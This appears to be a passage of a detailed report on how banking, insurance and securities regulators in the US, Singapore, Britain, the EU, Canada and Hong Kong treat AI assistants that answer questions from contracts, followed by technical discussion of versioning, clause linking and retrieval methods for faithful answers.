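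The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the umbrella group for state supervisors, released an AI supervisory framework on 16 September 2026, before the OCC acted. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the framework as a resource to help state examiners assess the use and risks of AI. The framework covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank firms, which include many mortgage lenders and money transfer companies.

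State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The share is high because most small banks have state charters, while many of the largest have national ones. The playbook Pape describes contains questions that examiners may ask, documents they may request and tiers for sorting uses of AI by risk. It also covers the generative systems that federal model risk management guidance leaves out, according to PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026).

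A state-chartered bank also has a federal supervisor, either the Federal Reserve or the FDIC, so one supervisor's examination manual can cover an assistant that the other's MRM guidance does not. The bank will have to prepare for the more detailed questions. By November, PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) was reporting that state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision and setting more concrete expectations for how firms document its use, manage its risks and protect consumers. For a document assistant, useful records would include a list of the sources it searches, the name of the person who keeps them current and the results of tests against the original texts.

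### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC signalled in the spring that guidance on AI governance was coming, as the law firm Goodwin noted in *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). On 4 November the OCC published Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), with a framework for examiners attached. The OCC takes the term "super intelligence" (SI) from an executive order, and even a modest tool for searching procedures counts as SI. The OCC discloses that it used SI to help prepare the framework and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

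The OCC's framework gives examiners points to consider and sets no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Many banks will probably do so anyway. Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) reports that banks typically comply closely with such guidance, although it is not legally binding. The OCC plans to update the document regularly as the technology changes.

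According to a footnote, the MRM principles in April's Bulletin 2026-13 apply to SI that is neither generative nor agentic, so the new framework is "more applicable" to generative and agentic SI. This partly fills the gap critics had complained of. But examiners should not treat SI as a separate category of risk. If an assistant misstates a loan term, for instance, the bank should handle the error as part of its ordinary operational and compliance risks.

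Controls may become stronger as the potential consequences of failure grow, regardless of how sophisticated the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. Similarly, the same language model could need light controls when it drafts replies for employees to check and much stronger ones when it answers customers directly.

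The framework has sixteen components grouped under six pillars. The examples in the table below are invented and do not come from the OCC.

| Pillar | What it covers | Illustration: an assistant for questions about loan agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The actions the system may carry out | It may quote an agreement but may not waive a fee |
| Risk | The consequences if an output is unfit for its purpose | A customer pays late after reading a wrong due date |
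| Control | Measures against unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | An employee reads the clause before replying |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable for it | A named manager receives regular error figures |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Staff return to ordinary search if the assistant fails |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls continue to work | Test results, change records and internal audits |

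Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that some established principles of model risk management (MRM) may be instructive for development, validation and monitoring. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of this work to the consequences of the use and to how quickly the system changes. It may also adapt the work because a vendor continually updates the system, or because the system is non-deterministic, meaning it can give different answers to the same question. A single test is therefore limited evidence, because a tester who asks about the unoccupied home might read "21 days" and a later customer "30 days".

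According to the same summary, monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The distinction matters for contracts. If only one policy in fifty had an endorsement changing the unoccupied period, an assistant that ignored every endorsement would be right about that period for 98% of policies, but wrong for every customer whose period differs from the one in the booklet.

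Testing is part of the assurance pillar. The OCC sets no pass mark for it, but its range, rigour and frequency may depend on how material the use is, and higher-consequence uses may warrant more independent validation. Documentation and auditability also belong to this pillar, but documentation starts before deployment, when a bank may record what a system is designed to do and not to do, which data it can reach, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. For a document assistant, the record could state that the system answers only from contracts in force and passes on any question they do not settle.

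Data governance bears most directly on the documents themselves. It may cover the quality and lineage of data, meaning where the data came from and what has happened to it since. It may also cover data the system creates, including logs, outputs and embeddings, the numerical representations of text that search software uses to find similar passages. If a bank replaces a superseded agreement but forgets to update the embeddings, the old terms could remain in the search index.

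When a bank classifies a use by risk, it may weigh explainability along with factors such as reversibility, autonomy and the impact on customers. A system that is hard to explain might therefore need stronger controls, but the bank does not have to explain the system's internal computations to use it. The summary's account of compliance similarly treats opacity as something that can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a breach of the law.

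None of the sixteen component titles mentions hallucination, grounding (tying answers to supplied documents) or a model's internal mechanisms, which interpretability research studies. Examiners would most naturally raise these topics under testing, monitoring or explainability. The OCC's April bulletin and the Federal Reserve's cover letter don't mention them either, which is unsurprising because neither covers generative AI.

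### Brokers and insurers

In Regulatory Notice 24-09, of June 2024, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms, reminded firms that its rules apply whatever technology they use, including generative AI. The notice created no new requirements. FINRA has also told firms that they are responsible for their communications whether a person or a machine writes them. The tribunal in *Moffatt* reached much the same conclusion about Air Canada's chatbot, but FINRA can discipline a firm without waiting for a customer to sue.

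FINRA has been more direct than the banking agencies about wrong answers. Its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, warns of hallucinations, which it describes as inaccurate or misleading output presented as fact, such as misinterpretations of rules, regulations or policies. The report suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, track which model version they used and have people review the outputs. A firm that received a complaint could then check the logs to see what the model had told the customer. If the logs also included the passages the search had supplied, the firm could tell whether the search had failed or the model had misread the passages.

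Insurers answer mainly to the states, whose commissioners coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI for states to issue as their own, and roughly half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, insurers should maintain a written programme for the AI systems they use in decisions that affect consumers. The programme should cover governance, testing, internal audit and outside vendors, in proportion to the risk of harm. The bulletin's definitions include generative AI, so it has no equivalent of the federal banking exclusion.

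The bulletin rests on existing laws, including those on unfair claims practices. The NAIC's model law on these practices, which many states follow, prohibits insurers from knowingly misrepresenting policy provisions to claimants. It applies when the conduct is flagrant, or frequent enough to suggest a general business practice. A single honest error, such as the assistant in the unoccupied-home example telling one claimant 60 days instead of 21, would probably not violate this law. The insurer would be in a much weaker position if it learned of the problem and kept the assistant running while more claimants received the same wrong answer.

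The NAIC has also developed an evaluation tool, which is a set of questionnaires that examiners can send to insurers. Twelve states began piloting it in early 2026. The questionnaires cover how much an insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. In August, PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) described AI governance as moving "from the policy manual into the examination file".

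| Instrument | Date | Who is covered | Binding? | Implication for answers from documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | April 2011, replaced April 2026 | Banks under the Federal Reserve and OCC, later also the FDIC | Issued as guidance; GAO classed it as a rule | Outcomes analysis suits them, but the definition of a model fits poorly |
| NAIC model bulletin | December 2023 | Insurers in states that issue it | The laws behind it are | Insurers should test and govern systems that affect consumers |
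| FINRA notice and oversight report | June 2024 and December 2025 | Brokerage firms | The rules behind them are | Firms are responsible for what a chatbot tells customers; the report names hallucination as a risk |
| SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 | 17 April 2026 | Banks, mainly those above $30 billion in assets | No | Language models are out of scope; search software may be in scope |
| CSBS playbook | 16 September 2026 | State-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbanks | No; a resource for examiners | Examiners may ask questions and request documents about generative AI |
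| OCC Bulletin 2026-54 | 4 November 2026 | Banks that the OCC supervises | No; a resource for examiners | Stronger controls may be appropriate where a wrong answer could do more harm |

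## What regulators elsewhere ask

US federal banking agencies excluded generative AI from their guidance on model risk. Singapore's regulator explicitly included it, and Canada's defines a model broadly enough to cover it. Hong Kong's regulators have issued circulars specifically on generative AI, while Britain and the European Union rely mainly on general law about how firms treat customers. A firm's sector can matter as much as its country, since Britain's guidance on model risk covers banks but not the household insurer in the unoccupied-home example.

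### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and its regulator of banks, insurers and brokers, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and AI agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. An insurer in Singapore therefore does not need to work out whether its assistant counts as a model.

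Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. Firms should make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout a system's life, manage the risks of AI from third parties, and apply the guidelines in proportion to the risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the board and senior management should set the firm's appetite for AI risk and its policies.

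Firms should meet the guidelines' expectations on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life cycle controls and staff capability by 7 October 2028. The second date probably matters more for preventing wrong answers. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025), a law firm's summary of the draft, lists testing, explainability, third-party AI and monitoring under life cycle controls, and the final guidelines keep the draft's four areas. An insurer could therefore have a named person in charge of its assistant a year before MAS expects it to have full testing in place.

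Some of the earlier work would still help with testing. The draft expected firms to identify where they use AI, keep an inventory and assess how material the risk of each use is, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. The inventory was to record both systems and models, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*. For a document assistant, the system would include the search software and the document store, and the model would be the language model that writes the answers. Separate entries would help the insurer notice when a vendor replaces only the model.

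Under the draft, materiality depended on the impact of a use, the complexity of the technology and the firm's reliance on it. An assistant that answers customers directly would therefore probably be rated more material than one that helps claims handlers, as it would under the OCC's framework.

Firms also remain responsible for AI that someone else developed, operates or provides, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). This affects most insurers, because they rent their language models. An insurer can test such a model's answers against its own policies. A vendor's general test results are a poor substitute because they won't include the insurer's endorsements.

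Before drafting the guidelines, MAS warned in its 2024 review of banks' practices, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, that wrong information from a chatbot could lead to complaints, bad publicity and damage to a bank's reputation. These are harms to the bank, whereas the customer in the unoccupied-home example would mainly worry about paying for the water damage.

The clearest change from the draft of 13 November 2025 is the timetable. MAS had proposed a single 12-month transition period, according to Linklaters' *MAS proposes comprehensive AI risk management guidelines*, but the final version gives firms 24 months for the life cycle controls and capability. In *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions*, Linklaters judged the draft less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act but detailed enough to require major compliance work. Giving firms an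 extra year for the most technical part is a reasonable response to that concern.

MAS kept the principle of proportionality after its consultation. ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, supported it and opposed blanket requirements, and MAS reported strong support among respondents generally. Under the draft, firms that had built AI into their business processes needed comprehensive measures, while lighter users needed only basic policies. An insurer whose assistant answers customers would find it hard to qualify as a lighter user.

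The MAS guidelines don't bind firms as legislation does, and failing to follow them is not in itself an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm's risk. Two handbooks give more detail. One is from the industry consortium MindForge and is part of a toolkit described in Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*. The other is the Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2026). MAS also plans to consult firms in 2027 on further guidance for agentic AI.

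### United Kingdom

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers.

The PRA's main text on model risk is Supervisory Statement SS1/23, which took effect on 17 May 2024. It sets expectations rather than rules, and applies to banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk.

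SS1/23 suits language models better than the US guidance does because the PRA's definition of a model allows both inputs and outputs to be qualitative, so a written answer about a loan agreement can be a model's output. When a bank uses a vendor's model, the PRA expects the bank to satisfy itself that the validation met the bank's own standards, and also to validate its own use of the model. Checking the vendor's validation may be difficult with a rented language model, since the vendor may disclose little about how it built and tested the model. The bank can validate its own use much more easily, by asking the assistant questions about its own agreements and checking the answers.

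SS1/23 does not apply to insurers, so the household insurer has to look mainly to the FCA's rules, which are binding. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, firms must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Their communications must equip customers to make effective, timely and properly informed decisions. A separate rule requires insurers to take reasonable steps to make their communications clear, fair and not misleading. Insurers must also handle claims promptly and fairly and not reject them unreasonably.

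The FCA did not write these rules for language models, but they apply easily to the unoccupied-home example. A customer who asks before a trip how long cover lasts and reads "60 days" cannot make a properly informed decision about coming home by the 21st. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to test, where appropriate, whether customers can understand their communications. The sentence "your cover continues for 60 days" would do very well in such a test because it is short and clear, so an insurer needs a different test to find out that it is wrong.

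In September 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty and the regime that makes named senior managers accountable for their areas. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised this as a "wait-and-see" approach. It wanted the FCA to publish, by the end of the year, practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI and who is accountable when it causes harm. An advantage of the FCA's approach is that its rules already cover a wrong answer, whatever technology produced it. But an insurer still has to decide for itself how much testing amounts to "reasonable steps", and it may find out only after a complaint that it did too little.

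### European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law and places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Two are specific to finance: assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores (except to detect fraud), and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

Neither household insurance nor answering questions about a contract is on the list of high-risk uses. A bank's assistant that explains loan terms would also normally fall outside it, but that could change if the bank used the same system to help decide who gets a loan. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and build in automatic logging. People affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation of the system's role.

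These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the uses described above. The postponement would not affect the household insurer's assistant, because the duties do not cover it. A lighter duty does apply, which requires providers to design systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An insurer that offers an assistant under its own name would probably count as a provider. Customers cannot learn from such a notice whether the assistant's answer matches their policy.

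In August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), which coordinates national insurance supervisors, issued an opinion on AI systems in insurance that the AI Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. The household assistant is one of these systems. The opinion, addressed to national supervisors, explains how they should apply existing insurance law to AI in proportion to the risk of each use. It creates no new duties for insurers.

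The opinion covers data governance, record-keeping, fairness, explainability, human oversight, accuracy and security. Several of these are relevant to answers drawn from documents. EIOPA expects insurers to keep records of their data and methods so that others can trace and reproduce results. It also expects explanations to suit the audience, since a customer needs a simpler explanation than an auditor. Where a system is too complex to explain fully, an insurer can compensate with other measures, such as human oversight.

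Some of the law behind the opinion is stricter than the opinion itself. The Insurance Distribution Directive, which member states have written into national law, requires the information that distributors give customers to be fair, clear and not misleading. Under the directive, distribution includes helping with a contract in the event of a claim, and an insurer that deals directly with its customers can be a distributor. An answer about the burst pipe could therefore fall under this duty.

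The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) adds a duty to explain some decisions. If a firm makes a decision solely by automated means, and it has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, that person has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone operator had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a customer must receive an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over an algorithm would not be enough.

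An assistant that only answers questions about cover probably makes no such decision. That changes if the insurer lets the same software reject claims without human involvement.

### Canada

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's federally regulated banks and insurers, published a new version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027 and extends the guideline to insurers. The previous version covered only institutions that take deposits, such as banks.

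OSFI's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning methods that process input data to generate results. The results don't have to be numbers, so an assistant that writes answers counts as a model. E-23 covers a model's design, independent review, deployment, monitoring and retirement, and the amount of work required depends on the risk rating the firm assigns it. E-23 also applies to models from vendors.

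The OSFI expectations most relevant to a document assistant are that the data behind a model be suitable for its use and that firms watch for a decline in performance after deployment. The first can reasonably be read to cover the document store, because an assistant that searches superseded booklets has unsuitable data even if the language model works perfectly. The second would apply when the insurer issues a new endorsement and the assistant keeps quoting the old limit.

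Guideline E-23 is not legislation, but OSFI expects firms to follow it and can intervene if they manage model risk badly. OSFI is mainly concerned with the soundness of the institution, while the provinces largely regulate how insurers treat customers. Some insurers have provincial charters and fall outside E-23, so a Canadian household insurer has to check which government supervises it to know whether the guideline applies.

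### Hong Kong

Hong Kong's banking and securities regulators have both written specifically about generative AI. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued a circular on consumer protection. The HKMA expects banks in the early stages of using generative AI with customers to keep a human in control, so that outputs are accurate and not misleading. It also expects them to tell customers when the technology is in use, and to consider letting customers opt out or ask for a person to step in.

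The Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers and fund managers, published a circular on AI language models in November 2024. It identifies hallucination as a risk and treats investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk uses. For these, a firm should validate the model and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The firm should also test whether the output remains reliable when a prompt is reworded. In the unoccupied-home example, a tester might ask "how long can I leave my house empty?" and then "does my cover lapse while I'm abroad?", and compare the periods in the two answers.

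Both circulars state what the regulator expects and create no new statutory rules, although a firm that ignores them may have to justify itself to its supervisor. Neither is addressed to the household insurer, which is regulated by a third body, the Insurance Authority. The insurer could still use the SFC's checks, since they suit questions about a policy just as well as questions about an investment.

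### What the household insurer would have to do

The table applies these texts to the household insurer and its assistant. "Inferred" marks a conclusion a careful reader might draw but the regulator has not stated explicitly.

| Place | Do the main texts bind the insurer? | Test for faithfulness? | Explain an answer? | Record the clause used? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | No, but MAS may weigh compliance | Testing expected, probably by October 2028; faithfulness inferred | Explainability expected in proportion to risk | Inventory of AI expected; clause inferred |
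| United Kingdom | Yes, the FCA's rules do | Inferred from the rule against misleading information | Required in a response to a complaint | Adequate records required; clause inferred |
| European Union | The laws do; EIOPA's opinion does not | Accuracy expected; faithfulness inferred | Required for some fully automated decisions | Records of data and methods expected; clause inferred |
| Canada | No, but OSFI expects compliance | Review and monitoring expected from May 2027; faithfulness inferred | Explainability expected in proportion to risk | Inventory of models expected; clause inferred |
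| Hong Kong | The circulars address banks and securities firms | Inferred by analogy | Inferred by analogy | Inferred by analogy |

The rules on misleading information require something closer to correctness than to faithfulness. An insurer that measured only faithfulness could score very well and still break these rules, because an answer faithful to the base wording alone would mislead the customer. The tests should therefore compare each answer with the contract in force as well as with the passages the model was given.

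Duties to explain can also differ in what they require. In Britain, an insurer that receives a complaint must explain its assessment and decision to the customer. If it rejected the claim for the burst pipe, it could explain its decision by quoting the endorsement's 21-day limit, without describing how the language model works.

When software alone decides a claim, the European court's words "actually applied" may require the insurer to give more than a valid contractual reason. Suppose the pipe had burst on the 40th day and the system had rejected the claim because it assumed the market's usual limit of 30 days. The insurer could later cite the 21-day endorsement, which gives a valid contractual reason for the same result. On a strict reading, it would still not have explained the procedure it applied to this customer. No regulator discussed here clearly requires an insurer to examine a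 model's internal computations to establish how it reached a decision. The problem would usually not arise if a person checked the endorsement and made the decision.

Records are the easiest of the three to provide. British insurers must already take reasonable care to keep adequate records of their regulated business, and supervisors in Singapore, the EU and Canada expect documentation of the systems. An inventory can show that the insurer used a particular assistant in March, but not which page the assistant relied on to answer one customer. That would require storing the question, the passages with their version dates, and the answer. These records may reveal when a named customer's home was empty, so data protection law in Britain and the EU also requires the insurer to keep them secure and delete them once it no longer needs them.

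## Preparing the documents and finding the right clause

An insurer can record which version of a clause was used for an answer only if someone noted the version when loading the document. Staff also have to decide which texts count as sources and which clauses belong together before the software searches them. A mistake at this stage can make an answer wrong even if it accurately reflects the passages the model was given.

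### Deciding which text is in force

A household insurer holds many texts of differing authority about the same cover, including policy booklets, endorsements, marketing summaries, telephone scripts and old editions of all of these. An endorsement overrides the booklet, but a marketing summary or telephone script does not. The insurer can leave summaries and scripts out of the document store, or label them so that the system never cites them as contract terms.

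Search software cannot determine which edition of a clause applies, because it treats two editions as almost identical. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 547 questions about five British Acts of Parliament, stored in 355 versions from different dates. An ordinary RAG system answered only 21% to 26% of the questions correctly, depending on the language model. The paper's own system identifies the document and version a question concerns, searches only there, and keeps a separate record of changes between versions. It answered 68% to 75% correctly.

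Simple labels may be enough to achieve much of this gain. On a companion set of questions about software manuals, ordinary RAG scored 40.5% with one model. Filtering passages by document and version raised this to 85.5%, and the full system reached 94.4%. Stuhlmann and colleagues did not try the simple filter on the legal questions, which a language model wrote and no lawyer reviewed. Even with these weaknesses, the gap is so large that labelling versions is probably still justified.

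The labels should include dates. *Accurate Legal Reasoning at Scale* (2026) describes contract software that gives each version of a clause a start date and an end date. It allows no gaps or overlaps between versions, and only the latest version may lack an end date. The right version is then the one in force on the date the question concerns. For a claim on a household policy, this is usually the date of the damage. If a pipe burst in February and an endorsement took effect in March, a claims handler who asks about the damage in April needs the February terms.

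### Keeping related clauses together

In the unoccupied-home example, the booklet and the endorsement are both in force, so dates alone are not enough to find the right clause. The 60-day clause is still correct for every customer without the endorsement. The store therefore needs a link between the clause and the endorsement that changes it, applied only to policies with that endorsement.

In *Inject or Navigate?*, Hany, ElSheraey and colleagues (2026) describe such links in their company Syntheia's software, which indexes legal documents. When the search selects a clause, the system also fetches every provision the clause refers to. It marks definitions so that it can fetch them too, and it instructs the model that a later amendment overrides the original wherever the two conflict. An insurer would also need links in the other direction, from a clause to the provisions that refer to it.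 A standard booklet doesn't mention an endorsement that the insurer later wrote for one customer, so the only reference connecting them is in the endorsement.

The original agreement matters as much as the amendment. In one early test, Hany and colleagues accidentally included amendments without the agreements they amended, and 11 of the 15 questions became unanswerable.

Defined terms can change an answer as much as an endorsement can. Suppose the policy defines an "unoccupied" home as one in which nobody has slept. A neighbour's daily visits to feed the cat would then not make the home occupied, but a model given the 60-day clause without the definition could easily conclude that they did.

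Exclusions also need to stay in the same passage as their exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tests models on a clause based on real insurance wording for construction projects. The policy never pays to repair a defective part, but it pays for other property that the failure damages. It does not pay for property that builders damage only to reach the defect, unless the project is worth at least £100 million. Even then, it does not pay for such damage if the defect is in the design, unless the project is worth at least £500 million. If a passage left out the £100 million exception, a model would wrongly reject a claim for property damaged to reach a workmanship defect on a £200 million project.

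Tables need similar care. If software turns a table of interest rates into a single string of numbers, the model may not be able to tell which rate applies to cash withdrawals. *XL-DocBench* (2026) contains 1,519 expert-checked questions about long professional documents, including legal and financial ones. Of these, 36.6% require a table, chart or figure, and 72.6% require evidence from more than one page. For the test in *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences*, Hiray, Shah and colleagues (2026) converted credit card agreements from PDF to Markdown, a plain-text format that can keep rows and columns, and checked the results by hand. A firm with thousands of contracts might check only a sample, but the pages with limits, rates and fees deserve priority.

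### Splitting and searching

Once the documents are in order, software splits them into passages called chunks. The simplest method cuts the text every few hundred words, which can separate a rule from its exception. Splitting at clause boundaries makes this happen less often, but a complete clause may still make little sense alone. For example, understanding "Costs shall be reimbursed in the cases referred to in paragraph 4(1)" requires reading paragraph 4(1) too.

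Software can then search the passages in several ways:

- **Keyword search** looks for the words of the question. The usual formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for the length of the passage.
- **Embedding search** compares the embeddings of the question and each passage, which are lists of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, so a question about a "holiday" can find a clause about an "unoccupied" home.
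- **Hybrid search** combines the two scores. It suits contracts in principle, because customers paraphrase but clause numbers and defined terms require exact matches.
- **Reranking** takes a shortlist from one of these searches and uses a slower model to compare the question with each passage more closely. It can improve the order of the shortlist but cannot add a passage that the first search missed.

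Contextual retrieval is meant to help with passages that make little sense alone. A language model reads the whole document and adds a short description to each passage before it is indexed. Anthropic, which introduced the method, reported that it cut failed searches by 35%, or by 67% when combined with keyword search and reranking.

In *CRAwLeR*, Jalocha and Michelsen (2026) tested contextual retrieval on 458 questions about Danish and Polish laws, each written so that the right passage made sense only through a cross-reference. They had removed every question that ordinary keyword or embedding search could handle. Contextual retrieval placed the right passage among the top ten results for 55% of the Danish questions and 59% of the Polish ones. With a smaller model writing the descriptions, these figures fell to about 40% and 42%, while changing the embedding model made almost no difference.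 Some descriptions just repeated the passage or gave the wrong topic. Generated descriptions are therefore useful in addition to explicit links but are a poor substitute for them.

### A search system trained on financial rules

Many banks cannot send confidential questions to an outside company's model. *Automated Regulatory Compliance Question Answering in Financial Services with Domain-Adapted Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Deußer, Pillai and colleagues, September 2026) examines how well small models running on a firm's own computers can answer questions about financial rules. It uses ObliQA, a set of questions about the rulebooks of the financial centre Abu Dhabi Global Market, and a second set about Australian case law.

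In the published version of ObliQA, the same rulebooks supplied both training and test questions, so a system could receive credit for finding a passage it had already learned in training. The researchers divided the 40 documents again so that none appeared in more than one part. They trained on 32 documents with 20,573 questions and reported results on six others with 3,191 questions, leaving the last two documents unused. They lost 989 pairs of questions and passages in the new split, all from questions that needed several passages.

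Their search system began with LegalBERT, a small language model trained on legal text. They improved it in three stages:

1. They rewrote each question as a claim, hid about 80% of the claim's words, and trained the model to restore them from the passage that answered the question. This taught it to recognise what a passage supports.
2. They adjusted the embeddings so that each question moved closer to its own passage and further from other passages.
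3. They added keyword search, with a weight of 20% against 80% for the embeddings.

The table shows Recall@10, which here is how often the right passage appeared in the top ten results. For the financial rules, the system searched 13,705 passages.

| Search method | Financial rules | Australian case law |
|---|---|---|
| LegalBERT before further training | 25.6% | 19.0% |
| After stage 1 | 49.5% | 72.6% |
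| After stage 2 | 73.2% | 91.1% |
| After stage 3 | 77.4% | 92.3% |
| Keyword search alone (BM25) | 67.8% | not reported |
| Best general-purpose embedding model (E5-large-v2) | 75.8% | not reported |

The improvement over the original LegalBERT is large, but the lead over E5-large-v2, which had no training on these rulebooks, is only 1.6 points. Deußer and colleagues also chose the length of the second training stage using the same validation documents they used for the reported scores, so the small lead may be slightly overstated. Their system's main advantage is that it nearly matches or beats a model about three times its size. A bank with less time could start with an existing embedding model and add keyword search.

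The researchers then gave the retrieved passages to five small language models and scored answers to 150 questions with a measure called RePASs:

RePASs = (E − C + O + 1) / 3

E measures how well the passages support the answer's sentences, C measures how far the passages contradict those sentences, and O is the share of the passages' obligations that the answer covers. The result lies between 0 and 1. The researchers also fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 150 to 200 examples. About 30% of these lacked the right passage, to teach the models to indicate when the documents did not settle a question. As a control, the researchers asked two models the same questions without any passages.

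| Model | No passages | With passages | With passages, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.657 | 0.668 | 0.725 |
| Teuken-7B | 0.662 | 0.673 | 0.713 |
| Gemma-2-2B | not tested | 0.594 | 0.666 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores of all three models in the table but failed for technical reasons on the other two. One of those two, a DeepSeek model, scored highest of all, at 0.735, without fine-tuning. It covered far more obligations than the others, but the passages supported less of what it wrote. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised Qwen's score as much as fine-tuning did but lowered the scores of three other models. On the Australian questions, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen and Gemma did worse than the originals, so a bank that works under several rulebooks may need separate training examples for each.

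The control casts doubt on all these answer scores. Without passages, the models misstated obligations and cited nothing, yet they scored only 0.011 lower than they did with passages. Vague answers lose points for leaving out obligations but recover some because they say little that the passages could contradict. The search results are more reliable because the researchers checked them directly against the known passages. All the texts were public and in English, and the study did not test internal policies or tables.

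### The whole contract or selected passages

A firm can give the model a whole contract instead of first searching for the relevant clause. Some models now accept about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, so a typical agreement in the credit card study, at about 9,000 words, fits easily.

Models can answer more accurately when they receive complete documents instead of search results. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, tested small models on 162 questions about factory equipment. The models answered 73.1% correctly with three complete manuals and 65.4% with embedding search, but the complete manuals used 26 times as many tokens per question.

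Besides costing more, long inputs can make models perform worse. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, showed that this can happen even when models can recite the relevant evidence exactly. Newer models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5 to 15 points between 128,000 and a million tokens, while some other models declined abruptly. *LEAPS* (2026) tested inputs of up to 512,000 tokens and found that performance on state tracking fell as the text grew. State tracking means following how something changes through a text, which is similar to applying a series of amendments.

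These lengths far exceed one household policy, but a bank's full set of procedures may reach them. Search also works poorly at that scale. In an artificial test, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) planted pairs of facts in a text of a million characters. The search had to return 920 passages, more than a fifth of the text, to reliably include both facts.

Loan agreements with many amendments fall in between. Hany and colleagues compared the two approaches on six deal documents, including credit agreement amendments, totalling about 163,000 tokens. A judge model rated answers from embedding search with reranking as equal to answers from the full set of documents on 16 of 18 questions. It rated the full set higher on the other two, which drew on several cross-referenced clauses. The version with explicit links tied with the full set on all 18. Adding keyword search made the results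 slightly worse in this study, because it favoured long passages and roughly doubled the text sent to the model.

This evidence is encouraging but weak, because a vendor tested its own product on very few questions and a tie could mean that both answers were wrong. The cost analysis is more widely useful. Model providers charge less for text they have recently processed, so after about seven questions in one sitting, supplying a whole 35,000-token document became cheaper than searching it.

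Giving the model the complete contract also helps when the contract doesn't address the question. If a search returns nothing relevant, the model cannot determine whether the clause is absent or the search missed it. But models can still misinterpret a missing clause. *A Benchmark for Gap and Overlap Analysis* (2026) includes an insurance contract with no clause on policy loans, and all three models tested treated the omission as a refusal.

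For a question about one customer's policy, it is usually best to find the policy by its number and give the model all of it, including every endorsement. Search is more useful for large rulebooks and collections of procedures.

### The missed endorsement

Suppose the household insurer uses passage search. Clause 7 of its booklet, which begins "If you are away from home", stops cover for water damage after 60 days. The customer's endorsement reads only "In clause 7, replace 60 with 21."

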